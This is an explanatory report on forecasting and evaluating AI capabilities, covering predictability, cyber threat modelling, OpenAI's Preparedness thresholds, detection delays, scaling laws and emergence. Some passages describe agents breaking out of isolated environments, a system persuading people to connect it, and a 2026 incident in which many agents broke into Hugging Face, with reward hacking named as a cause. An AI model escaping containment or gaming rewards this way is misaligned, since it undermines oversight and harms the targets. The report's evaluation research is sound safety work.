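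Time limits weaken as computers get faster, but a faster computer doesn't help much when the system has to wait for events in the world. A participant in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* distinguishes tasks by how hard it is to collect data on them and by how serious errors are. A system designing a drug can't observe in a week how patients fare after five years, although a more capable system might predict the answer from existing data and rely less on a trial. When errors are serious, a system also can't safely learn by trial and error.

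Physical limits are the most certain bounds on what a system can do, but they are usually too loose to be useful. For example, knowing the speed of light doesn't help predict whether an agent can break into a server.

Developers often limit what a system can access, but these limits may hold only while the system lacks the skill to get around them. For example, OpenAI's isolated environment kept its agents off the internet only while they were unable to break its software. A computer with no network hardware is a stronger barrier, because getting past it takes more than finding a flaw in a program. Even then, a system that can communicate with people might persuade someone to connect it. Overseers should therefore check whether any proposed bound depends on the system being bad at something.

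### Predicting success instead of behaviour

Judges can't expect to predict every action of a more capable system, so Zhou and colleagues propose predicting validity indicators instead. These are measurable outcomes of using an AI system, such as whether its answer is correct, whether a trip ends safely or how long a reply takes. Someone who asks a language model for a speech may want the wording to surprise her, but she would still like to know beforehand whether the speech will be offensive. Similarly, someone could predict that Deep Blue will win a chess game without predicting its moves.

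The main example compares six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. Each averages 62.5% performance across roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. System A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a simple formula with one variable predicts it well. System B is equally easy to predict from the fog. Predicting C and D requires both variables, and the results of E and F show no clear pattern with either variable.

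The average doesn't show these differences. If each trip either succeeds or fails, the best forecast for a passenger who knows only the average is a 62.5% chance of success on every trip, which gives an average squared error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Information about the road would bring this error close to zero for system A but hardly change it for system F.

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor in a chosen family can achieve:

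*Q* = min over *p̂* in *F* of E[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)]

Here *v* is the actual outcome, *p̂* is a predictor's forecast, *S* is a penalty for bad forecasts (such as the squared error), E is the average over cases, and *F* is the set of predictors that someone has the resources to build. Predictability therefore depends on the predictor. An engineer with years of driving records may be able to predict a system that a passenger cannot.

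Predictability also differs from performance. A system that always fails is as predictable as one that always succeeds, so nobody should choose a system for its predictability alone. When a system succeeds only some of the time, a predictor can help identify what Zhou and colleagues call the validity envelope, the conditions under which the system should work. For example, a car that fails in fog can still be useful if its owner knows not to drive it then.

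This approach only partly escapes Vinge's principle. A person from the eleventh century could not have predicted from a sketch that an air conditioner would work, but could have switched one on and felt the cold air. Judges can learn to predict success by observing results if they can recognise success and can tolerate some failures while they learn. They can't learn this way from plans whose harm appears years later or can't be undone.

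### When a weaker system is the better choice

Suppose a delivery company can buy one of two self-driving vans. The erratic van completes 90% of its trips, and nobody can tell in advance which ones it will fail. The fog-limited van completes 80%. It fails only in fog, which affects the other 20% of trips, so the company can send a human driver on those. If a failed trip costs *F* and a human driver costs *H*, the erratic van costs 0.1*F* per trip on average and the fog-limited van costs 0.2*H*. The fog-limited van is the better choice if a failure costs more than twice as much as a driver. If a failure costs less than that, or no driver is available, the erratic van is better.

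*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to question answering. In its illustration, one system answers 66% of questions correctly and another 50%, but a predictor forecasts the weaker system's successes with less than a quarter of the squared error it makes on the stronger system's. A user who can tolerate only a few errors can therefore safely give more questions to the weaker system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar case from a real contest, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which agents competed in a virtual environment. An entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable.

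The argument works only if someone can predict the failures, which is often difficult. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that simple predictors could identify almost no group of questions that a model would answer correctly more than 95% of the time. Those models are now old, and better predictors may find more such groups.

More recent evidence suggests that gains in performance don't automatically bring predictability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times to measure how consistent an agent's results were. If *p* is the success rate on a task, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds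 half the time. They found that accuracy had risen much faster than overall reliability, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The agents also reported how confident they were after each task. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. But an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help a user decide which answers to check. The agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures had generally improved on simulated customer service. On GAIA, a test of web research and other assistant tasks, it had not noticeably improved, and it was worse in some of the newest models. Both findings rest on small sets of tasks, 26 for customer service and 165 for GAIA, with one scaffold for each.

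### Systems that are strong at some tasks and weak at others

Vinge's principle is easiest to apply to an agent that is better than its judges at everything relevant. A commenter on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* objected that the page alternated between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. In the second case, the commenter thought, most of the key difficulties arise at intermediate levels of power. Even Deep Blue was not an ideal agent, since analysis of its logs found several big mistakes.

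The objection doesn't refute the principle's logic, but it limits where the principle applies. Judges can be outmatched on one part of a job and still be able to spot errors in another, so they need a separate estimate for each kind of task. A system's weak skills may also limit what it can achieve with its strong ones. An agent that is very good at finding software flaws but poor at covering its tracks may be unable to carry out a long, secret attack. This limit lasts only until the next model improves or a human accomplice supplies the missing skill.

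Surprising behaviour is also harder to interpret when a system's abilities are uneven. An observer who sees a strange move by a player she knows to be far better than she is should conclude that its position is stronger than she had thought, whereas a strange action by a language-model agent may be an insight or a blunder.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is inconsistent. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, which is consistent (such as always picking the same wrong answer), and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Across the tasks they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions,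 but equally consistent or less so on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A failing system would then be more like RandomBlue than Deep Blue, and its individual failures would be hard to predict even for observers who understood its average behaviour well. But they tested models from 2025, mostly on tasks with a known right answer. In the July incident, by contrast, hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same misguided end. Hägele and colleagues do expect reward hacking, which OpenAI named as a main cause of that incident, to become relatively more important.

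Inconsistency offers little protection against an attacker who can make many attempts. The commenter on Arbital's page argued that control systems should work across a wide range of capabilities, so designers would not need to know exactly where a system surpasses its judges.

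## Turning a feared outcome into something that can be predicted

Evaluators who need a separate estimate for each kind of task must first choose the tasks. Threat modelling turns a broad fear that the next model will be "dangerous to hospitals" into specific questions that people can forecast, such as whether it will take over a particular simulated network within eight hours without help. The broad fear can't be usefully forecast, because people could still disagree about whether it had come true after watching the model work.

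### From a harm to a list of tasks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how leading AI companies approach threat modelling in cybersecurity. Analysts start from a severe outcome, often one that has happened before, such as the 2017 NotPetya attack, in which malicious software spread through companies worldwide. They specify who the attacker is and write out the kill chain, the sequence of steps the attacker has to complete. Then they look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most would-be attackers today, and ask where an AI system would help.

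For example, suppose the feared outcome is that a small criminal group with little technical skill shuts down a hospital network for a week.

| Step | What stops the group today | Capability that would remove the obstacle | Task that testers can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how the target is set up | Very little, since much of this is public | Collecting and sorting information | Describe a fictional organisation's systems from its documents |
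| Get in | Few people can find a usable flaw | Finding and exploiting flaws | Break into practice programs with planted flaws |
| Spread through the network | It takes experience, and mistakes set off alarms | Planning over many steps and recovering from errors | Take over a simulated network |
| Keep the systems down | Backups, and staff who can restore them | Anticipating how defenders will respond | Run an exercise against human defenders |

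If the group must complete all four steps, and its chances at them are 90%, 5%, 10% and 80%, its overall chance is the product, about 0.4%. A model that makes information-gathering perfect hardly changes this. A model that raises the chance of getting in to 50% brings the total to 3.6%, and one that also raises the chance of spreading to 50% brings it to 18%. Forecasters should therefore concentrate on the two middle steps and consider them together, because most of the danger comes from a model that removes both bottlenecks.

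The percentages in a real threat model are mostly expert guesses, and they change with the attacker. A state intelligence agency might already succeed at every step, so an AI model would mainly let it attack more targets at once. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies' thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though the latter may be able to do the most harm.

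Companies also have to choose which harms to analyse this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, older tools could not already cause the harm, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability makes sense for a testing programme, but it leaves some serious threats without a threshold. For example, OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in a lower category partly because nobody can fully study that risk without classified information.

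### What precursor tasks can prove

The tasks in the last column of the table are proxies, or stand-ins for an attack that nobody can ethically stage. Some are also precursor tasks, which a system would be expected to master before it acquires the feared capability. A model that can't exploit a planted flaw in a practice program probably can't break into a hospital's defended network by exploiting an unknown one. Failure at a precursor task is therefore evidence that the model lacks the feared capability, provided the testers got the model's best performance. Success doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the real attack is much harder.

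A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog edited by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, warns that each test a model passes leads to a harder one, so a dangerous model could arrive before anyone has agreed what would show that it is dangerous. When models passed tests of biological knowledge, sceptics could reasonably reply that knowledge is not laboratory skill. Testers then wrote questions about fixing failed experiments, but once models pass those, sceptics can say that a novice wouldn't know what to ask. The post recommends starting from a "gold standard" test, one realistic enough that a pass would justify costly precautions, and working backwards. Its example is a trial in which untrained people try to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with an AI mentor.

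Developers need both an easier precursor task and a harder gold-standard test. If a model fails the precursor task, that supports a claim that it is safe, and if it passes the gold-standard test, that supports a claim that it is dangerous. A model that passes the precursor task but fails the gold-standard test might be either, and more models will fall into this range if the tests are further apart in difficulty.

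The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three methods, each of which takes more resources than the last. Developers can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, test it on a suspected bottleneck in an attack, or simulate a large part of the attack. Testing bottlenecks takes fewer resources than simulation but relies on experts having identified the right ones. A model that fails at inventing new biological threats might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail the test alone, using one to generate good ideas and the other to carry them out.

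### The five-step process and its assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, reconstruct the process that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to follow for models that don't exist yet:

1. Work out how future AI systems could cause harm.
2. Identify precursor capabilities that should appear before the dangerous ones.
3. Design proxy tasks that measure those precursors.
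4. Try to get the current model to do the tasks.
5. If it ever succeeds, stop development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place.

The process works only if the list of threats is complete. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might eventually justify assuming this for misuse, but not for a system acting on its own, which may notice routes to harm that no human has considered. They make the same distinction for elicitation.

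The proxies also have to track the real capability, so that a system that fails a proxy can't do the dangerous task. This isn't the case when there is another way to do the task. In the hospital example, a model that failed every test of exploiting software flaws could still get the group in by writing messages that trick an employee into revealing a password. Testers can add a test of persuasion, but only after they have thought of that route. A proxy can also mislead if it tests one agent and the danger comes from many, as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

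Finally, the precursors have to appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they argue that nobody can rigorously show that dangerous capabilities in general follow such an order. If two abilities depend on the same underlying skill, a model may gain both at once.

Even when the precursor appears before the dangerous ability, the gap between them may be too small to give enough warning. Suppose the dangerous ability appears at three times the training compute of its precursor, and the developer runs tests each time compute has grown fourfold. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, on a logarithmic scale, both abilities will appear between the same two tests about 21% of the time. If the tests work, testing at every doubling would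 always catch the precursor first, but the developer might have to build its safeguards before compute grew another 50%.

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model gives mixed evidence about warning time. OpenAI had already rated earlier models High for cyber capability, the level below Critical. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of evaluations in August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The earlier High ratings had given some warning. But OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements, so it had not finished preparing by the time it found that Astra might be Critical.

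Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development when the justification is inadequate. They think developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions. If they are right, a strict version of this rule would halt work on any system regulators considered high-risk. A milder version that required only publication would still let outsiders see which assumption a safety claim depends on.

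### Kinds of threshold

A threshold states the level at which particular safeguards become due. Developers and regulators can set one in several ways.

| Threshold | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer knows it before training | Better data or later training can add ability with little extra compute |
| Benchmark score | 80% on a set of security puzzles | It is cheap, and others can repeat it | The answers may leak, and scores can't go above 100% |
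| Uplift to a class of user | Novices succeed twice as often with the model as with the best alternative | It is close to the harm | It requires slow, costly trials with people |
| Autonomous performance | An agent takes over a simulated network unaided | It tests a whole chain of steps | Simulations often have no defenders |

Of these thresholds, only training compute can be determined before a model exists, so it is useful for deciding which models to examine. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using it as a first filter and then comparing the new model with a reference model. Most of its members define their cybersecurity thresholds by capability, usually the ability to significantly help people with little expertise or to carry out whole attacks autonomously. A threshold could also specify an unacceptable level of risk directly, but someone would then have to estimate the likelihood and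 severity of the harm.

Some companies' thresholds are much easier to check than others. One of Meta's three cyber thresholds involves taking over a well-protected corporate network, such as one that is "Fully patched, MFA-protected" (MFA requires a second proof of identity at login). An engineer could build that network and see whether a model gets in. Google DeepMind's threshold in the Forum's comparison is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply it, someone has to estimate how many attacks would follow and how much damage they would do.

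### The wording of OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's cyber thresholds contain some terms that testers can measure and others that need judgement. The table quotes both levels from the *Preparedness Framework* in full, divided into phrases. An exploit is a working way to attack through a flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | OpenAI's wording | What testers can measure | What needs judgement |
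|---|---|---|---|
| High | "The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Time, cost and staff per attack, with and without the model | Which bottlenecks matter, and when one counts as removed |
| High | "including by automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | The share of test networks taken over without help | What "reasonably hardened" means |
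| High | "OR by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The number of flaws found, and whether each exploit works | Which flaws would matter to a real attacker |
| Critical | "A tool-augmented model can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" | Whether each exploit works, and whether the flaw was already known | Which tools the model should have |
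| Critical | "of all severity levels" | The severity rating of each flaw | Whether a few examples at each level are enough |
| Critical | "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | The number of systems, and each occasion when a person stepped in | How many is "many", and which systems are "hardened" and "critical" |
| Critical | "OR model can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | Whether the attack succeeded from start to finish | Whether the strategy was new |
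| Critical | "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal" | The exact instructions the model received | How general a goal has to be |

Testers can usually measure whether an attempt worked and how much help the model had, but they must judge whether the target resembled a real one and how many successes are enough. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is limited agreement on best practice in security, so two companies could test against quite different "hardened" systems.

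To judge whether a model meets these definitions, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. It can then order more intensive investigations, such as attacks by human experts using the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. This flexibility helps when a test turns out to be faulty, but it means that no published number determines the result.

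### How late a test suite notices a dangerous capability

Even with a precise threshold, developers may notice that a model has crossed it only some time afterwards. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. Its main variables are:

- *y*, a level of danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10
- *y*ₜ, the true level of the newest system at time *t*, which nobody observes directly
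- *ŷ*, the highest level that the tests have detected so far
- *r*(*y*), the test sensitivity, which is higher where testers have put more effective effort into level *y*

Calling the danger threshold *D*, the probability that the tests have detected the crossing is:

*P* = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), integrated from *D* to *y*ₜ

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level contribute to this probability. Passing a test below the threshold doesn't show that a system has crossed it, and under the model's assumptions, a system always fails tests above its own level. Developers therefore need sensitive tests just above the threshold to notice a crossing quickly.

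Bova and colleagues compare high and low testing effort, and their figures match sensitivities of 2 for high effort and 0.5 for low effort. Once a system is one level past the threshold, the probability that the tests have detected the crossing is 86% at high effort and 39% at low effort. In the first two rows below, the threshold is at level 5. Systems gain one level per time step, and the average delay includes only crossings that the tests eventually detect.

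| Where the testing is | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Even across the whole scale | Almost never missed; average delay 0.5 | Missed just under 10% of the time; delay 1.5 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | Missed about 10% of the time; delay just under 0.5 | Missed about 40% of the time; delay 1.27 |
| Threshold moved above the point where testing drops off | Missed over 80% of the time; delay about 1 | Missed over 80% of the time; delay about 1 |

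With low effort, the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when testing gets worse, because the slowest detections become misses and drop out of the average. A developer that tracked only average delay would think its testing had improved.

The spacing of the tests also matters. If there are no tests between levels 5 and 6, the chance of noticing the crossing stays at zero until the system passes level 6, however good the harder tests are. The developer loses at least one time step, which might be a whole generation of models.

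The tests also underestimate how dangerous a system is. With constant sensitivity *r*, the average estimate settles about 1/*r* below the truth, which is half a level at high effort and two levels at low effort. Bova and colleagues find that a developer that tests only near its current estimate falls further behind over time, because it chooses where to test next using estimates that are already too low. A developer that tests only around a distant threshold doesn't see systems approaching it. They recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of testing and starting early, because a late start requires more spending in less time.

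These numbers only illustrate how the model behaves. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research and found it hard to infer test sensitivities from them. Their model also assumes that tests never raise false alarms, and it puts all danger on one scale, although real systems have uneven abilities. The warning about gaps depends less on the exact numbers, because a suite with no tests in some range can't detect progress within it.

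### How the failures show

Tests won't reveal a threat missing from the list, because nobody has written a test for it, so it is more likely to appear in an incident report. After an incident, developers can check whether their threat model covered it, and revise the model if it didn't. The Hugging Face break-in is a partial example. The *Preparedness Framework* had warned in 2025 that a model able to bypass isolated environments or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But at the High level, it required safeguards against misaligned models only for large-scale internal deployment, and the break-in came from an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

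A proxy has saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen quickly. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Another gain half as large would have taken the score to 100%. A slowdown near the top of a test can look like a slowdown in progress, so developers need harder tests ready before scores approach the maximum. They also need some unpublished tasks, whose answers are less likely to leak.

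When a threshold is too vague, nobody can say beforehand what result would show that a model had not reached it. Changing descriptions are another sign that a threshold is too vague. The trade publication TechInformed described OpenAI's High level as including zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is close to the framework's wording for Critical. When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, its *Path to Astra* (2026) described the level more loosely than the framework does. It changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step" and dropped the requirements that exploits cover all severity levels and that the systems be critical. OpenAI may only have been simplifying the language for the public, but outsiders can't tell which version it applied. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the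 thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating despite the vague wording, but a less cautious company could have used the same words to justify a lower one. Bova and colleagues suggest that testers record in advance what results they would expect if their current estimate of the danger were accurate, and what they would expect if it were too low. Before testing for a threshold like Critical, a developer could publish a list of target systems, how many of them a model must break into, and what help it may receive.

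## Forecasting a model's abilities from the scale of its training

Once a developer has written down which test results would show that a model is dangerous, it must estimate whether its next model will produce them. Before training begins, much of the evidence comes from the amount of compute the developer plans to use. A language model's loss falls along a regular curve as training compute grows, so a developer can train several small models and extend the curve to estimate how well a large one will predict text. Estimating which tasks the large model will be able to do takes a second, much less reliable step.

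### The loss law

The curve usually has this form:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A*·*C*^(−*a*)

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, and *L*(*C*) is the model's loss on text that it did not see in training. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The positive constants *A* and *a* set the size of the rest of the loss and how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this reducible part, *L* − *E*, by 10^(−*a*).

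Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and their losses are 2.700, 2.494 and 2.331. The loss fell by 0.206 and then by 0.163. The second drop is about 0.79 times the first, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.79, which makes *a* about 0.1. The first drop was therefore about 21% of the smallest model's reducible loss. That puts its reducible loss at about 1.0 and *E* at about 1.7. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP uses a thousand times the compute of the largest of the three, or three more tenfold increases. Its reducible loss should be a little over 0.3, and its total loss about 2.02.

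The calculation is sensitive to noise. If the third model's loss had been 0.01 higher by chance, the same steps would give 1.90 for *E* and a predicted loss of 2.08 for the large model. Developers therefore fit the curve to many runs instead of three. They also have to train every model the same way, because changing the data or the model's design can change the constants.

### From loss to a task score

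To forecast a task score, researchers often fit another curve that relates the score to the loss. It is usually S-shaped. Models with a high loss do no better than guessing, then scores climb quickly as the loss falls, and finally they level off near the maximum. For a test with four options per question, the curve might be:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20(*L* − *m*)))

The 0.25 is the score from guessing, *m* is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect, and the 20 sets how steeply the score rises. The table continues the example with two possible values of *m*.

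| Training compute | Loss | Score if *m* = 2.05 | Score if *m* = 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.70 | 25% | 25% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.49 | 25% | 25% |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.33 | 25% | 25% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.02 (forecast) | 73% | 40% |

The small models' scores fit both values of *m* equally well, so the developer can't tell from them whether the large model will score 73% or 40%. Even if the developer knew that *m* was 2.05, a small error in the predicted loss would cause a large error in the predicted score, because the curve is steep there. If the loss turned out to be 2.08 instead of 2.02, the score would be 52% instead of 73%.

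The way multiple-choice tests are scored can also make a model's abilities harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how these scores are calculated, using five families of models and twelve tests. The tester keeps only the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, rescales them to add up to 1, and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right option twice the probability that the small model did, but the tester marks its answer wrong because the wrong option's probability rose even more.

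Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each question's result followed training compute. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how much probability the model gives each wrong option, which the loss law doesn't predict.

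### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted the loss law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run started, and without using any of its results, the company very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data.

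OpenAI also forecast programming ability, measured on a set of small problems called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the final model's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI assumed that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, shrinks as a power of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that logarithm, the new pass rate is the square root of the old one, so 1% becomes 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75%. With a tenth of the compute that gives 1%, the pass rate would be 0.01%, and a tester would probably record a zero.

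Before training finished, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

This shows that a forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute can work, at least under favourable conditions. The method needs problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. Overseers are often most worried about abilities that none of the small models has shown. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

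### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called abilities emergent if they are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. They argued that nobody can predict these abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. If a dangerous skill emerged in this way, a developer could see many models in a row score zero on tests of it, then find that the next model could carry out an attack competently.

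In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps might appear only because of the choice of metric. They argued that all-or-nothing scores produce sharp jumps while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives a simple version of the idea, in which a score of *x*^*n* can seem to leap upwards even though *x* improves steadily.

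Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps to take over a simulated network, each step has the same chance of success, and one mistake ends the attempt.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

A tester who ran 100 attempts with the 0.9 model would see no successes about 60% of the time, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. Measuring single steps would have shown steady progress, from which the tester could have forecast the jump. This is a good reason to measure precursor tasks and partial progress as well as complete attacks.

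The step-by-step forecast still has wide error bars. If the tester estimates the next model's success rate at 0.98 per step, plus or minus 0.01, its chance of finishing a 50-step task is between 22% and 61%. Real agents also recover from some mistakes. Their steps differ in difficulty too, so a single hard step can keep the overall success rate near zero until the model masters it.

Several researchers have disputed the claim that a better metric makes the jumps disappear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object that some smooth metrics, such as the Brier score, don't measure the ability in question. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On a four-option test whose right answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages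 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, but neither model has learned anything about which answer goes with which question.

Jumps also persist under some continuous metrics. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports them on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, with models scored by the probability they gave the right answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where this happens, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

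The two sides disagree more about what happens inside a model than about what an overseer should do. If the jump comes from the metric, testers could track a smoother quantity, although they may not know what it is until the ability has appeared. Snell and colleagues point out that the quantity people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. A hospital's network stays up if the attacker fails at step 49, so the change from 0.5% to 61% matters to the hospital even if the success rate at each step rose gradually.

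### Fine-tuning small models to see an ability early

Snell and colleagues developed a way to forecast an ability while all the available models still perform at chance. They fine-tune the models, which here means training them further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to show the ability at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than a model given only a few examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, the ability appears in still weaker models.

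They describe the score as flat until the loss falls to a point *L*\*, and then rising in a straight line. The forecast has three steps:

1. Fine-tune several weak versions of a model, each on different amounts of task data, and test them.
2. Fit a formula for how *L*\* changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*. The one that worked best was *L*\*(*D*) = *u*·(log *D*)^*v* + *w*, where *u*, *v* and *w* are constants.
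3. Reduce *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to partly trained versions of the 3-billion-weight model from OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. These versions scored at or close to chance on all four tests. The researchers then checked the forecasts against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights. How far ahead the method worked depended on the test. On MMLU, the first models to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much compute as the models used to make the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 on CoLA (judging grammar) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

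A fourfold lead is useful but short, because a developer that increases compute tenfold between models could still go from a model with no sign of an ability to one well past the point where it appears. Snell and colleagues contrast the fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for a skill its small models already had.

They also counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, a fairly generous margin. In a further trial on APPS, a harder coding test, they forecast that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest Llama 2 model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion), compared with 70 billion for the existing one. If lowering the loss by 0.15 takes more than a fourfold increase in size, an error of 0.1 could put the predicted size off by a factor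 of two or three. Nobody could check the APPS forecast, because Meta did not train such a model on the same data.

To use the method on a dangerous ability, developers would have to fine-tune models on examples of the dangerous task and protect both the examples and the resulting models. The method may also work less well for agents. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may help little with work that combines many skills.

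### Warning signs inside a model

Another approach is to look for a change inside a model that comes before the ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tried to predict when, during a single training run, a small model would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Earlier research had found that a model first develops a previous-token head, a component that looks up the token just before the current one, so Howe used the formation of this head as an early sign of induction.

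In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points. To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. Most earlier work on warning signs had not measured false alarms, and Howe does not regard indicators that haven't been scored this way as forecasts.

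The alarm went off in all 30 models, typically 975 training steps before the model learned induction, or about 15% of the run. It ranked the models almost perfectly by when they would learn it. A rule based on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and applied it to new models. The predicted window contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different language.

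Howe next built a language designed to make the alarm fail, in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. The component formed in all 10 models that could not learn induction, so all 10 gave false alarms. A combined signal, which also required the first traces of the behaviour, gave no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked models across the experiments. This is a good result, but if the true false-alarm rate were 9%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 33 models.

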